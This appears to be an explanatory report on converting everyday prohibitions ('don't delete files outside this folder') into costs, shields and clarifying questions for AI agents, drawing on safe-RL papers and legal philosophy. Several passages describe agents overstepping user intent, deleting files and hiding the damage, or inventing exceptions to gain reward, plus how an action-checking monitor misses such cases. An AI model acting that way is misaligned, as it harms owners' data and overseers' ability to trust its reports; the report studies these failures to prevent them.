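# Telling an agent in everyday language what it must not do

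## From a sentence to a rule an agent can follow

In computing, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Its surroundings may be a maze on a screen, a factory floor or the files on a laptop. People who give an agent a task usually also have limits in mind, and they tend to state those limits in ordinary sentences. In this report, a prohibition is a sentence that states what an agent must not do, whatever its task.

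Much of the research on making agents obey such sentences comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to good outcomes. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. This setup does not take English sentences as input, so a person or program has to convert the sentence into a number that counts during training or into a block on certain actions. An agent built on a language model can process the sentence directly, but that does not by itself stop any action.

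### Two sentences

"Don't step on the lava" is an instruction for a grid world, a simulated maze of square tiles in which a character moves up, down, left or right. "Don't delete files outside this folder" is something a person might type to an assistant program before letting it tidy a computer.

The lava sentence is a condition on states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the character stands and what each tile contains. Every state in which the character stands on lava is forbidden, no matter how the character got there.

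The folder sentence is a condition on actions. The agent breaches it by issuing a delete command whose target lies outside the folder. A file missing from some other folder is not in itself a breach, since the owner may have deleted it. To detect a breach, a program needs to know the action (delete) and part of the state (where the file is).

The lava and folder sentences can both be expressed as a cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each sentence $x$ with a cost function $C^x(s,a)$, which takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns 1 if the agent has broken the prohibition and 0 if it has not. For the lava sentence it returns 1 whenever the character is on lava, and for the folder sentence it returns 1 whenever $a$ deletes something outside the folder.

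A programmer could write either of those in a few lines, at least for a tidy grid and a tidy disk. It gets harder fast. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, set the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" beside its mathematical form. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the formula is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} L_t \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} (1 - W_k) = 0.$$

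Here $t$ counts the steps of the run, and $T$ is the last one. $L_t$ is 1 if the character is in lava at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is defined the same way for water at step $k$. The sign $\prod$ multiplies the terms $1 - W_k$ for all the steps before $t$, which gives 1 if the character has not yet been in water and 0 if it has. A step therefore adds 1 to the sum only when the character is in lava and has not been in water earlier. The sum counts the offences in the whole run, and the rule requires it to be zero. A character that goes grass, lava, water, lava commits one offence, on the first lava tile. The second lava tile is allowed because the water came before it.

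Anyone can say the English sentence, but to write the formula a person has to know the notation, how the program numbers its time steps and which of its internal states count as lava. Small slips also change the rule. If $k$ runs to the end of the episode instead of stopping at $t-1$, the formula permits crossing the lava first, as long as the character gets wet later. Most users would never notice this error, and many programmers would miss it too.

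Notation is only one of the difficulties. Lou and colleagues point out that a designer who wants a robot to keep away from anything that might damage it has to know every harmful object in the environment before writing the cost function. If the designer forgets one, the robot has no protection against it.

### Where the cost goes

Once a cost function exists, there is a standard place to put it. The usual mathematical model of an agent at work is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. One run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Reinforcement learning looks for the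 policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it with any number of cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single prohibition the problem is

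$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The number $d$ is the cost budget, the total cost an agent may incur per episode, on average. Among the policies that stay within this budget, the best is the one that earns the most reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei call this framework the de facto standard for the field. In Yang and colleagues' version, the cost and the budget both depend on the sentence, because people state budgets in words too. One sentence in their collection lets the character walk on lava in special shoes, but at most five times.

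The budget limits only the average cost, which is a weakness for some prohibitions. If $d = 0.1$ and we ignore the discount $\gamma$, an agent that steps on one lava tile in every tenth run meets the budget. So does a tidying agent that behaves perfectly 999 times and then deletes a hundred files from the wrong folder. The formula treats the two agents alike, though the owner of the files would not. Setting $d$ to zero rules out both in theory, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Learning such a policy from samples is harder, and Yang and colleagues settle for few violations in expectation and leave strict zero to future work. Ray and colleagues list variants that fit rare disasters better. A designer can cap the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some level, the average cost over the worst few runs, or the expected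 cost in each state separately.

The alternative to penalizing a violation is to make it impossible. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces the forbidden ones. For the folder sentence, the shield could be a small program between the agent and the disk that checks where the target file is and refuses the command if that location is off limits. For the lava sentence, it would cancel "move up" whenever the tile above is lava. The same written rule can be used for either a penalty or a shield. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) expresses constraints in a formal language and uses them either as a cost function or to restrict the agent's actions.

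A cost shapes the policy during training, but afterwards the agent can still step on the lava. A shield intervenes at the moment of action, whatever the policy has learned, but whoever builds it has to know in advance which actions would break the rule. That is much easier on a grid where "up" always moves the agent up than for a robot on a wet floor, where the same action can have different results.

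### A prohibition is not an instruction

An agent that never moves obeys "don't step on the lava" but fails "go to the water". An instruction tells the agent what to do, so a learning system can try to turn the words more or less directly into behaviour. A prohibition only removes some of the ways of reaching the reward. As Yang and colleagues stress, the agent still has to find out for itself where the reward is.

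Many sentences are hard to classify as either a task or a lasting constraint. Yang and colleagues discuss an earlier dataset with commands such as "go past the house by the right side of the apple". This command restricts the path, but the restriction is part of the task and ends with it. Other sentences contain both a task and a lasting constraint. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) split the requirement to reach a goal eventually while always avoiding hazards into a goal condition and a safety condition. A single step on a hazard breaks the safety condition, even if the agent then reaches the goal.

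Keeping the two apart makes the prohibition easier to reuse. Ray and colleagues suggest that a reward function for assembling one product may be of little help with another, while a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is a conjecture about learned cost functions, but a plausible one. The folder sentence similarly applies whether the assistant is sorting photographs or freeing up disk space, so the user shouldn't have to teach it again for each job.

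### Why not just fine the agent?

Because reward and cost are both numbers, designers often skip the budget and simply subtract points from the reward for every violation. This works badly, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a key worth 3 points lies behind one tile of lava, with no way round. If the penalty for touching lava is 1 point, crossing still gains 2 points, so a well-trained agent crosses. If the penalty is 4 points, the agent stays away, but it will cross again if somebody changes the task and makes the key worth 10. The penalty has to be right relative to every reward on offer, yet the person who typed "don't step on the lava" never meant that a large enough reward would justify doing so.

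A very large penalty can also cause problems. Early in training an agent moves more or less at random, so it hits lava often and collects huge negative totals, while standing still incurs no penalty. Yang and colleagues warn that large negative rewards can destabilise training and produce agents that refuse to move at all. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties in Ant-Circle, a simulated robot task. With a penalty of 1 the agents violated the constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5 they never learned to earn reward. In that task, at least, there was only a narrow range between a penalty too small to enforce the rule and one too large to allow learning.

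A good value may well exist in between, but according to Ray and colleagues, a designer can't work it out from the desired level of safety before training, so finding it means training repeatedly. There may also be no good value. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning, gives a one-variable problem in which the aim is to minimise one quantity while keeping another under a limit. No fixed penalty leads to the best permitted solution. Each one gives either a solution over the limit or one so far below it that the minimised quantity is larger than necessary. The problem is worked out on paper and involves no trained agent, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

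Constrained training often uses penalties too, but the human picks a different number. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. Most people can say how many collisions they would accept, but hardly anyone can say how large the penalty for each should be in units of reward.

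Constraints leave two gaps. First, an agent can exceed its budget while it is still learning, which hardly matters when the hazard is simulated lava but matters a lot when the agent is working with real files. Second, someone still has to supply the cost function. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constrained training merely moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They reply that methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions.

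### The first constraint checker

*Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2020) seems to be the first work to train agents on written prohibitions of this sort, and it already used the idea of learning from human data. Prakash and colleagues, who presented it at an AI safety workshop in New York that February, noted that reward functions take expertise to write and often need rewriting for each new task, whereas people find it fairly easy to say what an agent should or shouldn't do.

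Their method has two parts. The first is a model called a constraint checker. To train it, Prakash and colleagues took short segments of trajectories, paired each with a sentence such as "don't use red door", and had a human label whether the segment broke the rule. From these examples, the checker learned to judge whether the agent's recent states violated a given sentence. The second part is the agent, which trains on its normal reward plus a term from the checker, $R_c$, that lowers the total when the agent violates a constraint. Prakash and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios in Mini-Grid, a family of simple grid worlds. They report that the agents solved their tasks while following the constraints, and could carry the skill over to other tasks.

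So by 2020, a sentence could change an agent's behaviour without a hand-written formula for each prohibition. The method was limited to structured sentences, which follow set patterns, and was not designed for a user who wrote "I'd rather you left the red door alone". It also needed labels, and Lou and colleagues object that in many tasks nobody has reliable ones. The checker's verdict became a negative reward, which brings the difficulty of choosing how large the penalty should be. Yang and colleagues identify this use of negative reward as the main difference from their own approach, which keeps the cost separate from the reward.

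### The order of the work

Whatever the method, somebody has to do five jobs, and they come in a natural order.

1. Settle what the sentence means. Does moving a file to the trash count as deleting it? Does lava that has cooled count as lava?
2. Ground it, which means linking its phrases to the states, objects or actions they pick out. "The lava" has to become particular tiles, and "this folder" a particular location on a particular disk.
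3. Choose between a cost and a shield. Simulated lava can tolerate a cost, since a few burnt characters harm nobody. For files without a backup, a shield looks the safer choice.
4. Train the agent against the cost, or put the shield in place and let it enforce the rule.
5. Test the result on wordings and surroundings that played no part in building it, preferably ones where breaking the rule would pay.

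An error at one step in this list affects the steps after it, but rarely those before it. If the grounding marks the wrong tiles as lava, a perfectly trained agent will avoid the wrong tiles, and a test that scores it against the same faulty marking will pass it.

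## What an everyday prohibition leaves unsaid

The first of the five jobs is to settle what the sentence means. This mostly takes more than knowing the definitions of its words, because people who state a prohibition leave out much that they expect the listener to fill in. But a cost function has to return 0 or 1 for every state and action, including those the speaker never thought of.

### Three gaps

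Suppose somebody tells a household robot not to go too close to the TV. The robot is too close at ten centimetres but not at four metres. At a metre and a half it is hard to say, and measuring the distance to the millimetre wouldn't help. The phrase "too close" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases in which a competent speaker who knows all the relevant facts still has no settled answer. For those cases, neither 0 nor 1 is clearly the right value of the cost function $C^x(s,a)$. Nobody can say exactly at what distance the borderline cases begin, either.

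Implicit scope is the part of a prohibition's reach that the speaker leaves to context. A person who opens the fridge and says "every bottle is empty" means the bottles in the fridge. Linguists call this domain restriction. Words such as "every" and "any" range over a set that the context supplies and the sentence doesn't mention. "Any" tends to widen this set, but within limits. Someone who says "don't delete any files" is probably not thinking of the temporary files that most programs create and remove as they run. The range of the bare word "files" in the folder sentence depends on context in much the same way. A prohibition has a scope gap when two or more cost functions fit its words, each gives a definite answer, and the answers differ for some state and action.

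Places, times and people raise the same difficulty. The folder sentence may or may not apply to a backup drive that the owner plugs in next week, or to a second program that the assistant starts. It can also be unclear whether the verb covers only doing the forbidden thing, or causing and allowing it as well. An agent does it by performing the action itself, causes it when another of its actions brings about the result, and allows it when the result is coming anyway and the agent could have prevented it. In a grid world with two characters, these correspond to stepping on the lava, pushing a companion onto it, and letting the companion wander in.

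An unstated exception is a case where the prohibition clearly applies but the speaker would still want the agent to break it. Suppose a fire is spreading through the maze, and the only way out crosses one tile of lava that will singe the character but not kill it. The cost function correctly returns 1 for stepping on that tile, but the person who typed "don't step on the lava" would want the character to cross it.

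You can usually tell the gaps apart by how the speaker reacts. If the rule is vague, an owner asked whether the robot went too close to the TV hesitates, even when they know all the facts. With a scope gap, the owner answers at once ("no, I didn't mean those files"), though another owner using the same words might have answered the other way. With an unstated exception, the owner says the agent broke the rule but was right to do so.

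### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers debated these gaps long before anyone tried to train an agent on a sentence, often using Hart's (1958) example of a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use it to communicate, and that around this core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

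Hart argues that logic cannot settle cases in the penumbra of a rule, such as whether roller skates count as a vehicle. He writes that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and a sound decision has to rest on some view of what the rule ought to be. A judge ruling on roller skates knows that she is making such a decision, but a programmer who writes a cost function that looks for delete commands may never notice that this also decides how to treat files that the agent merely empties.

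Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. He asked whether the rule would keep out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. As Schauer (2008) reads the exchange in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller mostly accepted what Hart said about the penumbra. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, so it ought to fall in Hart's core, but Fuller argued that even there the words alone do not decide whether the rule applies.

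Fuller thought cars look like an easy case only because every likely purpose of the rule would keep them out. A noisy car has to stay out whether the city wants quiet or wants to protect people on foot from injury. His second, harder example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a late train, sits upright and snores gently. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the letter of the law. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the man with the pillow and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law, and clearly expects the answer no.

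The dispute between Hart and Fuller affects how a designer writes an agent's cost function. If Hart is right about the core, the truck breaks the rule, and somebody has to grant an exception to let it in. If Fuller is right, the rule never covered the truck, so the agent needs no permission. On Hart's view, the designer can write the cost function from the rule's words and handle exceptions separately. On Fuller's, the cost function must include the rule's purpose from the start, and the speaker usually hasn't stated it.

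### What people do with such rules

Hart and Fuller both relied on their own sense of the language. Others have since asked larger numbers of people.

In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked 201 people from an online work platform, 232 law students and 96 American judges whether each of 25 objects is a vehicle. About a third of each group answered from their own sense of the word. These participants split roughly evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, and the judges among them were as divided as everyone else, despite their legal training.

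Reference works don't reduce the uncertainty about what "vehicle" covers either. Tobia gave some participants a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", and others a list of words that often appear near "vehicle" in news text, with sample sentences. Both groups saw an invented word in place of "vehicle", so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Nearly every judge given the definition counted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, while almost none given the usage data did. Measured against people's ordinary judgments, both tools usually gave wrong answers 20 to 35% of the time. Tobia's explanation is that definitions include everything that is technically a vehicle, while usage data mostly reflect typical ones. Small changes of wording can signal which sense a speaker means. For example, a ban on "any and all vehicles" plausibly covers bicycles,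 while a ban on "cars, trucks and other vehicles" plausibly doesn't.

The truck on the pedestal calls for a different experiment, one in which the text of a rule and its purpose give opposite answers. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, ran four. In one of them, 200 volunteers read about four rules, among them a man's ban on shoes in his home, which he made to keep it clean. Each participant judged cases of four types:

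| Type of case | Example | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks text and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Breaks text only (overinclusion) | Brand new, clean shoes | 62% |
| Breaks purpose only (underinclusion) | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Breaks neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

The text mattered more than the purpose, though the purpose clearly mattered. The pattern failed for one of the four rules, the ban on vehicles in the park. The harmless vehicle in that scenario was a toy car, and most participants seem to have decided that it wasn't a vehicle.

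An earlier study in the series, with 272 volunteers, described a restaurant owner who bans dogs because one has annoyed the customers. Of the people who read about a very quiet dog, carried in a purse and easy to mistake for a toy, 90% said that its owner had broken the rule, compared with 48% of those who read about a guide dog. Yet participants rated the two dogs as almost equally unlikely to bother other customers, 2.6 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Struchiner and colleagues do not dwell on this gap, which the rule's stated purpose can't explain. Presumably people considered the customer's need for the guide dog, which neither the rule nor its purpose mentions. An agent that followed only the ban's purpose would admit both dogs, and one that followed only its wording would turn both away, whereas many participants treated the two dogs differently.

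How the experimenters asked the question also changed the answers. In the last study, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that somebody had broken a rule. Some also rated, at the same time, whether the person deserved moral blame, and they saw more of a violation in overinclusion cases (4.58) than in underinclusion cases (3.45). Among those not asked about blame, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.46 and 3.54. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their moral verdict separately treat "did he break the rule?" as a question about the text. They leave open whether purpose is part of what people mean by a rule or a moral influence that distorts how they apply a purely textual idea.

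This affects methods that learn a prohibition from human labels, as the constraint checker of Prakash and colleagues did. Two teams could show labellers the same trajectories but train noticeably different cost functions because they asked slightly different questions. The volunteers here were recruited through social media, and about half of those in the four-rule study had legal training, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

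Two larger projects seem to disagree about how literally people read rules, though their findings may be compatible. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) report a survey experiment across 15 countries in which the dominant tendency was to follow the letter of a rule. The tendency varied markedly between countries and was stronger among legal experts. In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) tested the conventions that judges use for reading statutes on 4,500 people in the United States. They conclude that many of these conventions reflect an "intuitive anti-literalism" in the way ordinary people read rules. Both findings could hold if people use context to narrow what "vehicles" covers, which is hardly literal, and then apply the narrowed rule even to a harmless driver. Neither project supports a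 designer's hope that "what people ordinarily mean" will settle every case.

### The folder sentence, case by case

"Don't delete files outside this folder" looks more precise than a ban on vehicles. The table below lists nine situations that an assistant could plausibly meet while tidying a computer. The third column is a guess about a typical owner, and a particular owner might well disagree.

| Situation | By the letter | What the owner probably wants | Gap |
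|---|---|---|---|
| The agent puts a file from the desktop into the trash | Doubtful | No | Vagueness of "delete" |
| It moves a file from the desktop into the folder | Allowed | Depends on the file | Scope: which actions |
| It overwrites a file on the desktop with nothing | Allowed | No | Scope: the act or its result |
| It follows a link in the folder and deletes photos stored elsewhere | Depends on what "outside" means | No | Scope: which places |
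| It deletes its own temporary files, which the system keeps elsewhere | Forbidden | Yes | Scope: which files |
| It runs a clean-up script that also empties another folder | Doubtful | No | Scope: doing or causing |
| It notices that another program will delete old photos tonight, and does nothing | Allowed | A warning, at least | Scope: doing or allowing |
| A week later, the owner asks it to clear out the downloads folder | Forbidden, if the ban still holds | Yes | Scope: which times |
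| The disk is about to fill, and the only files it could spare are outside the folder | Forbidden | Perhaps | Unstated exception |

A rule against deleting files is vague about moving them to the trash, because recoverability comes in degrees and no exact number of days separates deleting a file from merely moving it. Few people would say that an agent has deleted a file if it sits in a trash folder that nobody ever empties. If the system empties the trash after a month, opinions will differ. If it does so after ten seconds, the agent has deleted the file by any reasonable standard.

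An agent told not to delete anything outside a folder can move a file into the folder and delete it there. Each step obeys the prohibition as worded, but the owner still loses the file. A cost function that depends only on the current state and action, as $C^x(s,a)$ does, cannot distinguish this deletion from an allowed one unless the state records where each file came from.

Overwriting a file with nothing is like the case of Fuller's man with the pillow. The file keeps its name and place but loses its contents. This is underinclusion, and it fits the three gaps less neatly than the other cases do. One could argue that it is a scope gap because the owner meant to forbid the loss and named only the usual way of causing it. A strict reader would say that the prohibition doesn't cover overwriting and that the owner should have added another. On either reading, a cost function written from the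 verb alone doesn't penalize the overwrite.

A link is a small entry in one folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. Deleting the link removes only the pointer, which is inside the folder. If the agent instead follows the link and deletes what it finds there, the path it uses still begins with the folder's name. A check on the path's text therefore approves the command, even though the photos are on another part of the disk. "Outside" can refer to the path or to the location on the disk. Each meaning gives a clear answer, but the answers differ, and more thought about the word would not resolve this.

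The temporary files and the full disk both look like cases in which the owner wants a deletion that the literal wording forbids, but they differ. If an agent clears away scratch files that it made ten minutes earlier, the owner will say that those were never the files in question. This is domain restriction, as with the bottles in the fridge. If the agent deletes forty gigabytes of old logs to keep a database running, the owner can't say the same, because the logs are files that were there before the agent came. The owner may be grateful, but the logs may also turn out to have been the only evidence in a billing dispute, which the agent had no way of knowing.

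Of the nine rows other than the trash and the full disk, six concern scope in the plain sense, or seven if overwriting counts. The list is invented, so the count proves little. Still, the legal debate concentrates on odd objects and exceptions for good causes, while a person who works with files is more likely to have trouble with a link or a script.

### After the breach

The folder sentence gives no guidance on what the agent should do after it deletes a file that it shouldn't have. Most owners would want the agent to stop, restore the file if it can, and report what happened.

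The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly awkward to write down. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming; if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them so. He doesn't go. The same structure fits the folder:

1. The agent ought not to delete the file.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent does not delete the file, it does not report a deletion.
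3. If the agent deletes the file, it ought to report a deletion.
4. The agent deletes the file.

All four sentences can be true together, and none follows from the others. If $O$ stands for "it ought to be that", $d$ for the deletion and $r$ for the report, the sentences become $O\neg d$, $O(\neg d \to \neg r)$, $d \to O r$ and $d$. In standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of "ought", something ought to be the case exactly when it holds in every ideal situation. The first two formulas therefore imply $O\neg r$, meaning that the agent ought not to report. The last two imply $O r$, meaning that it ought to report. The logic does not allow both, so formalizing the four sentences this way produces a contradiction.

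Rewriting the third line as $O(d \to r)$ removes the contradiction, but it also removes the line's content. In every ideal situation the agent deletes nothing, so "if it deletes, it reports" holds there automatically, and so does "if it deletes one file, it deletes ten more". A logic that describes only ideal behaviour therefore gives no basis for preferring an honest report to further deletions once the agent has deleted a file. Later logicians have mostly turned to a conditional "ought", which ranks the situations that are still possible after the breach.

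Cost functions have a milder version of the problem, which affects the two running examples differently. A character that has blundered onto the lava avoids further cost by getting out, because every step there counts. The folder cost counts only the delete command, so restoring the file does not reduce it. An agent that hides the deletion incurs the same cost as one that repairs it, and if repair takes time away from the task, the agent that carries on with the task instead earns more reward. A designer who wants the file back has to add a separate duty, with a cost for leaving the damage in place.

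### By the letter or by the purpose

The strongest reason to read a prohibition by its purpose is that an agent can obey the wording and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. An agent told not to delete anything on the desktop can empty every file there without breaking the rule, and no owner would accept "but I didn't delete it" as a defence. Lists of forbidden verbs don't help much, because a capable agent pursuing its reward has plenty of other commands to try.

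Someone has to supply the purpose, though, before a rule can be read by it. In *Purposes in law and in life*, De Almeida, Knobe and colleagues found across four studies that people use the same criteria to attribute purposes to rules as to physical objects. That is some reason to think the attribution isn't arbitrary. But the owner of the folder may want to prevent data loss, keep other programs working or preserve records for an auditor. All three purposes rule out deleting the tax files, but they differ on whether the agent may move a file, which loses no data but may break a program.

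Struchiner and colleagues, drawing heavily on Schauer's work, give several reasons to follow the letter of a rule. Applying a text takes less time and effort than working out the best result every time. It may also lead to fewer mistakes overall, because judging each case on its merits is hard and people are often wrong. A clear text also makes behavior more predictable, since people who disagree about what is good can still know what the text requires of them. Struchiner and colleagues quote the legal philosophers Alexander and Sherwin, who hold that even angels would need fixed rules if they were not omniscient. Similarly, an assistant with the best intentions can still lack relevant facts, such as the billing dispute.

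The coordination experiment by Hannikainen and colleagues supports this argument with behavioural evidence. When two players had an incentive to agree on their readings of a rule but could not communicate, they kept closer to its literal meaning. An owner who leaves an agent running overnight is in a similar position. The owner can guess how the agent will read "outside this folder" much more easily than what it will think the owner wanted.

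An artificial agent that may depart from a prohibition's text whenever the purpose seems to permit it can invent exceptions, and training gives it a reason to, because prohibitions usually keep the agent from some reward. If a learned judgment about purpose decides what counts as a violation, training will favour any error in that judgment that lets the agent collect more reward. A fixed text can contain errors too, but an owner can find them by reading it.

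The emptied file is a reason to read a prohibition more broadly than its words, and the full disk is a reason to read it more narrowly, but the agent doesn't need the same policy for both. An agent that reads the rule too broadly usually leaves something undone, which the owner can fix in the morning, while one that reads it too narrowly may destroy files permanently. That is a fair reason to let the rule's purpose add to what the agent must not do and to leave exceptions to the owner, who can grant them in advance or when the agent asks. The scratch files are consistent with this if the owner or the designer has settled beforehand which files the rule covers.

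Such an agent would be stricter than most of Struchiner and colleagues' volunteers, only 22% of whom saw a violation when an act went against a rule's purpose without breaking its wording. But the volunteers were judging whether somebody had broken a rule, not whether they would want an assistant to behave that way on their own computer. Widening a prohibition to cover its purpose also needs a limit. An agent that takes the purpose to be "nothing of value may be lost" will refuse to save an edited document over the old version. If the disk fills overnight and nobody answers the agent's question, it will let the database stop rather than delete the logs, though the owner might have preferred to lose them.

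## Settling unclear cases before the agent acts

The disk that fills overnight is awkward because nobody is awake to settle the unclear case when the agent meets it. People can settle many such cases earlier, such as whether moving a file to the trash counts as deleting it. A designer can make the agent treat every doubtful action as forbidden, or have it ask the owner. The owner can rewrite the prohibition to mention the trash, or mark each case in a list of examples as allowed or forbidden. These methods can be combined.

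### Forbidding whatever is unclear

A cautious default is the easiest option to set up. *ContextCov* (2026), a system that turns written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks, uses one. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", which names a program for installing software packages, it blocks the rival programs npm, yarn and bun everywhere, though a human reader might take the instruction more narrowly. As with the folder, the reasoning is that a wrongly blocked command is easier to fix than a missed violation.

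However, a checker that blocks unclear actions will also block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a programming assistant in which a language model checks the riskier actions before they run. The first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' work. At that rate, a job with a hundred harmless actions would have eight or nine false alarms. A second, more careful check of the blocked actions cut the rate to 0.4%. But the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first filter alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes,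 has not obviously agreed to overwriting the project's history.

### Deciding when to ask

To ask about everything unclear, an agent needs a way to tell what is unclear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, called KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. Its example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo has five steps.

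1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is the score $f(x)_y$ of option $y$ in situation $x$. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences keeps the length of a sentence from affecting its score.
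3. Before the robot goes to work, the researchers collect $N$ situations in which a person has marked the right option. For each they compute $1 - f(x)_y$ for that option, which is large when the model gave the right answer little weight. They sort these numbers and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\hat{q}$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user will accept.
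4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least $1 - \hat{q}$.
5. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks an option or stops the robot.

With 400 marked situations and an accepted error rate of 15%, $\hat{q}$ is the 341st smallest number. If that number is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that scores 0.3 or more. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.8 and no other option reaches 0.3, the robot goes ahead.

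The technique behind this, conformal prediction, comes with a guarantee. If $C(x)$ is the set of surviving options and $y$ the right one, then

$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 marked ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. This is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold a little to make the guarantee hold for their particular set with 99% confidence. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by its least confident step.

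The argument holds even with a poor model, because the robot then asks for help more often. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot settled on a right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With GPT-3.5, an older model, the plans were right equally often, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of trials. A robot that never asked and always took the top option had a right plan only 62% of the time. Ren and colleagues designed the scenarios to be ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen would presumably ask less often.

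For the folder sentence, the options would be readings, such as "deleting includes moving to the trash" and "deleting means permanent removal". The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration set, so an agent calibrated on sorting photographs has no guarantee on a database server. The text also has to mention everything relevant, so the guarantee doesn't cover a case where the agent mistakes a link for an ordinary file. Finally, the method assumes that there is a right answer, which is reasonable for a scope gap but doubtful for a vague phrase, since the owner may not decide what it means until asked.

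The guarantee also gives every error the same weight, so an agent could be right 85% of the time and make all its mistakes on family photos. Lowering $\epsilon$ helps, but the agent then asks more questions, and 400 examples support an error rate no lower than 1 in 401. Below that, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, so the agent can't rule out any option and has to ask every time.

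A simpler approach is to tell a language-model agent when to ask. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes both vague instructions ("Be careful with unclear requests") and explicit ones, which tell the model to ask only if the missing information could change whether it should answer. The paper's general finding is that such prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses or complies, and do less to improve its ability to tell safe requests from harmful ones. If the same holds for questions, an instruction to ask will make the agent ask more often without making it better at judging when to ask.

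Unprompted, agents seem to ask too little about limits. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance and that the agents seldom asked about them. A user could sensibly require the agent to ask before it does anything irreversible. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) similarly scores agents on how they act when the user's intent is unclear, giving 40% of the marks, the largest share, for changing nothing until the ambiguity is settled and 25% for asking or safely putting the matter off. Looking around without changing anything is fine if the agent stays within its assigned area.

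### What questions cost

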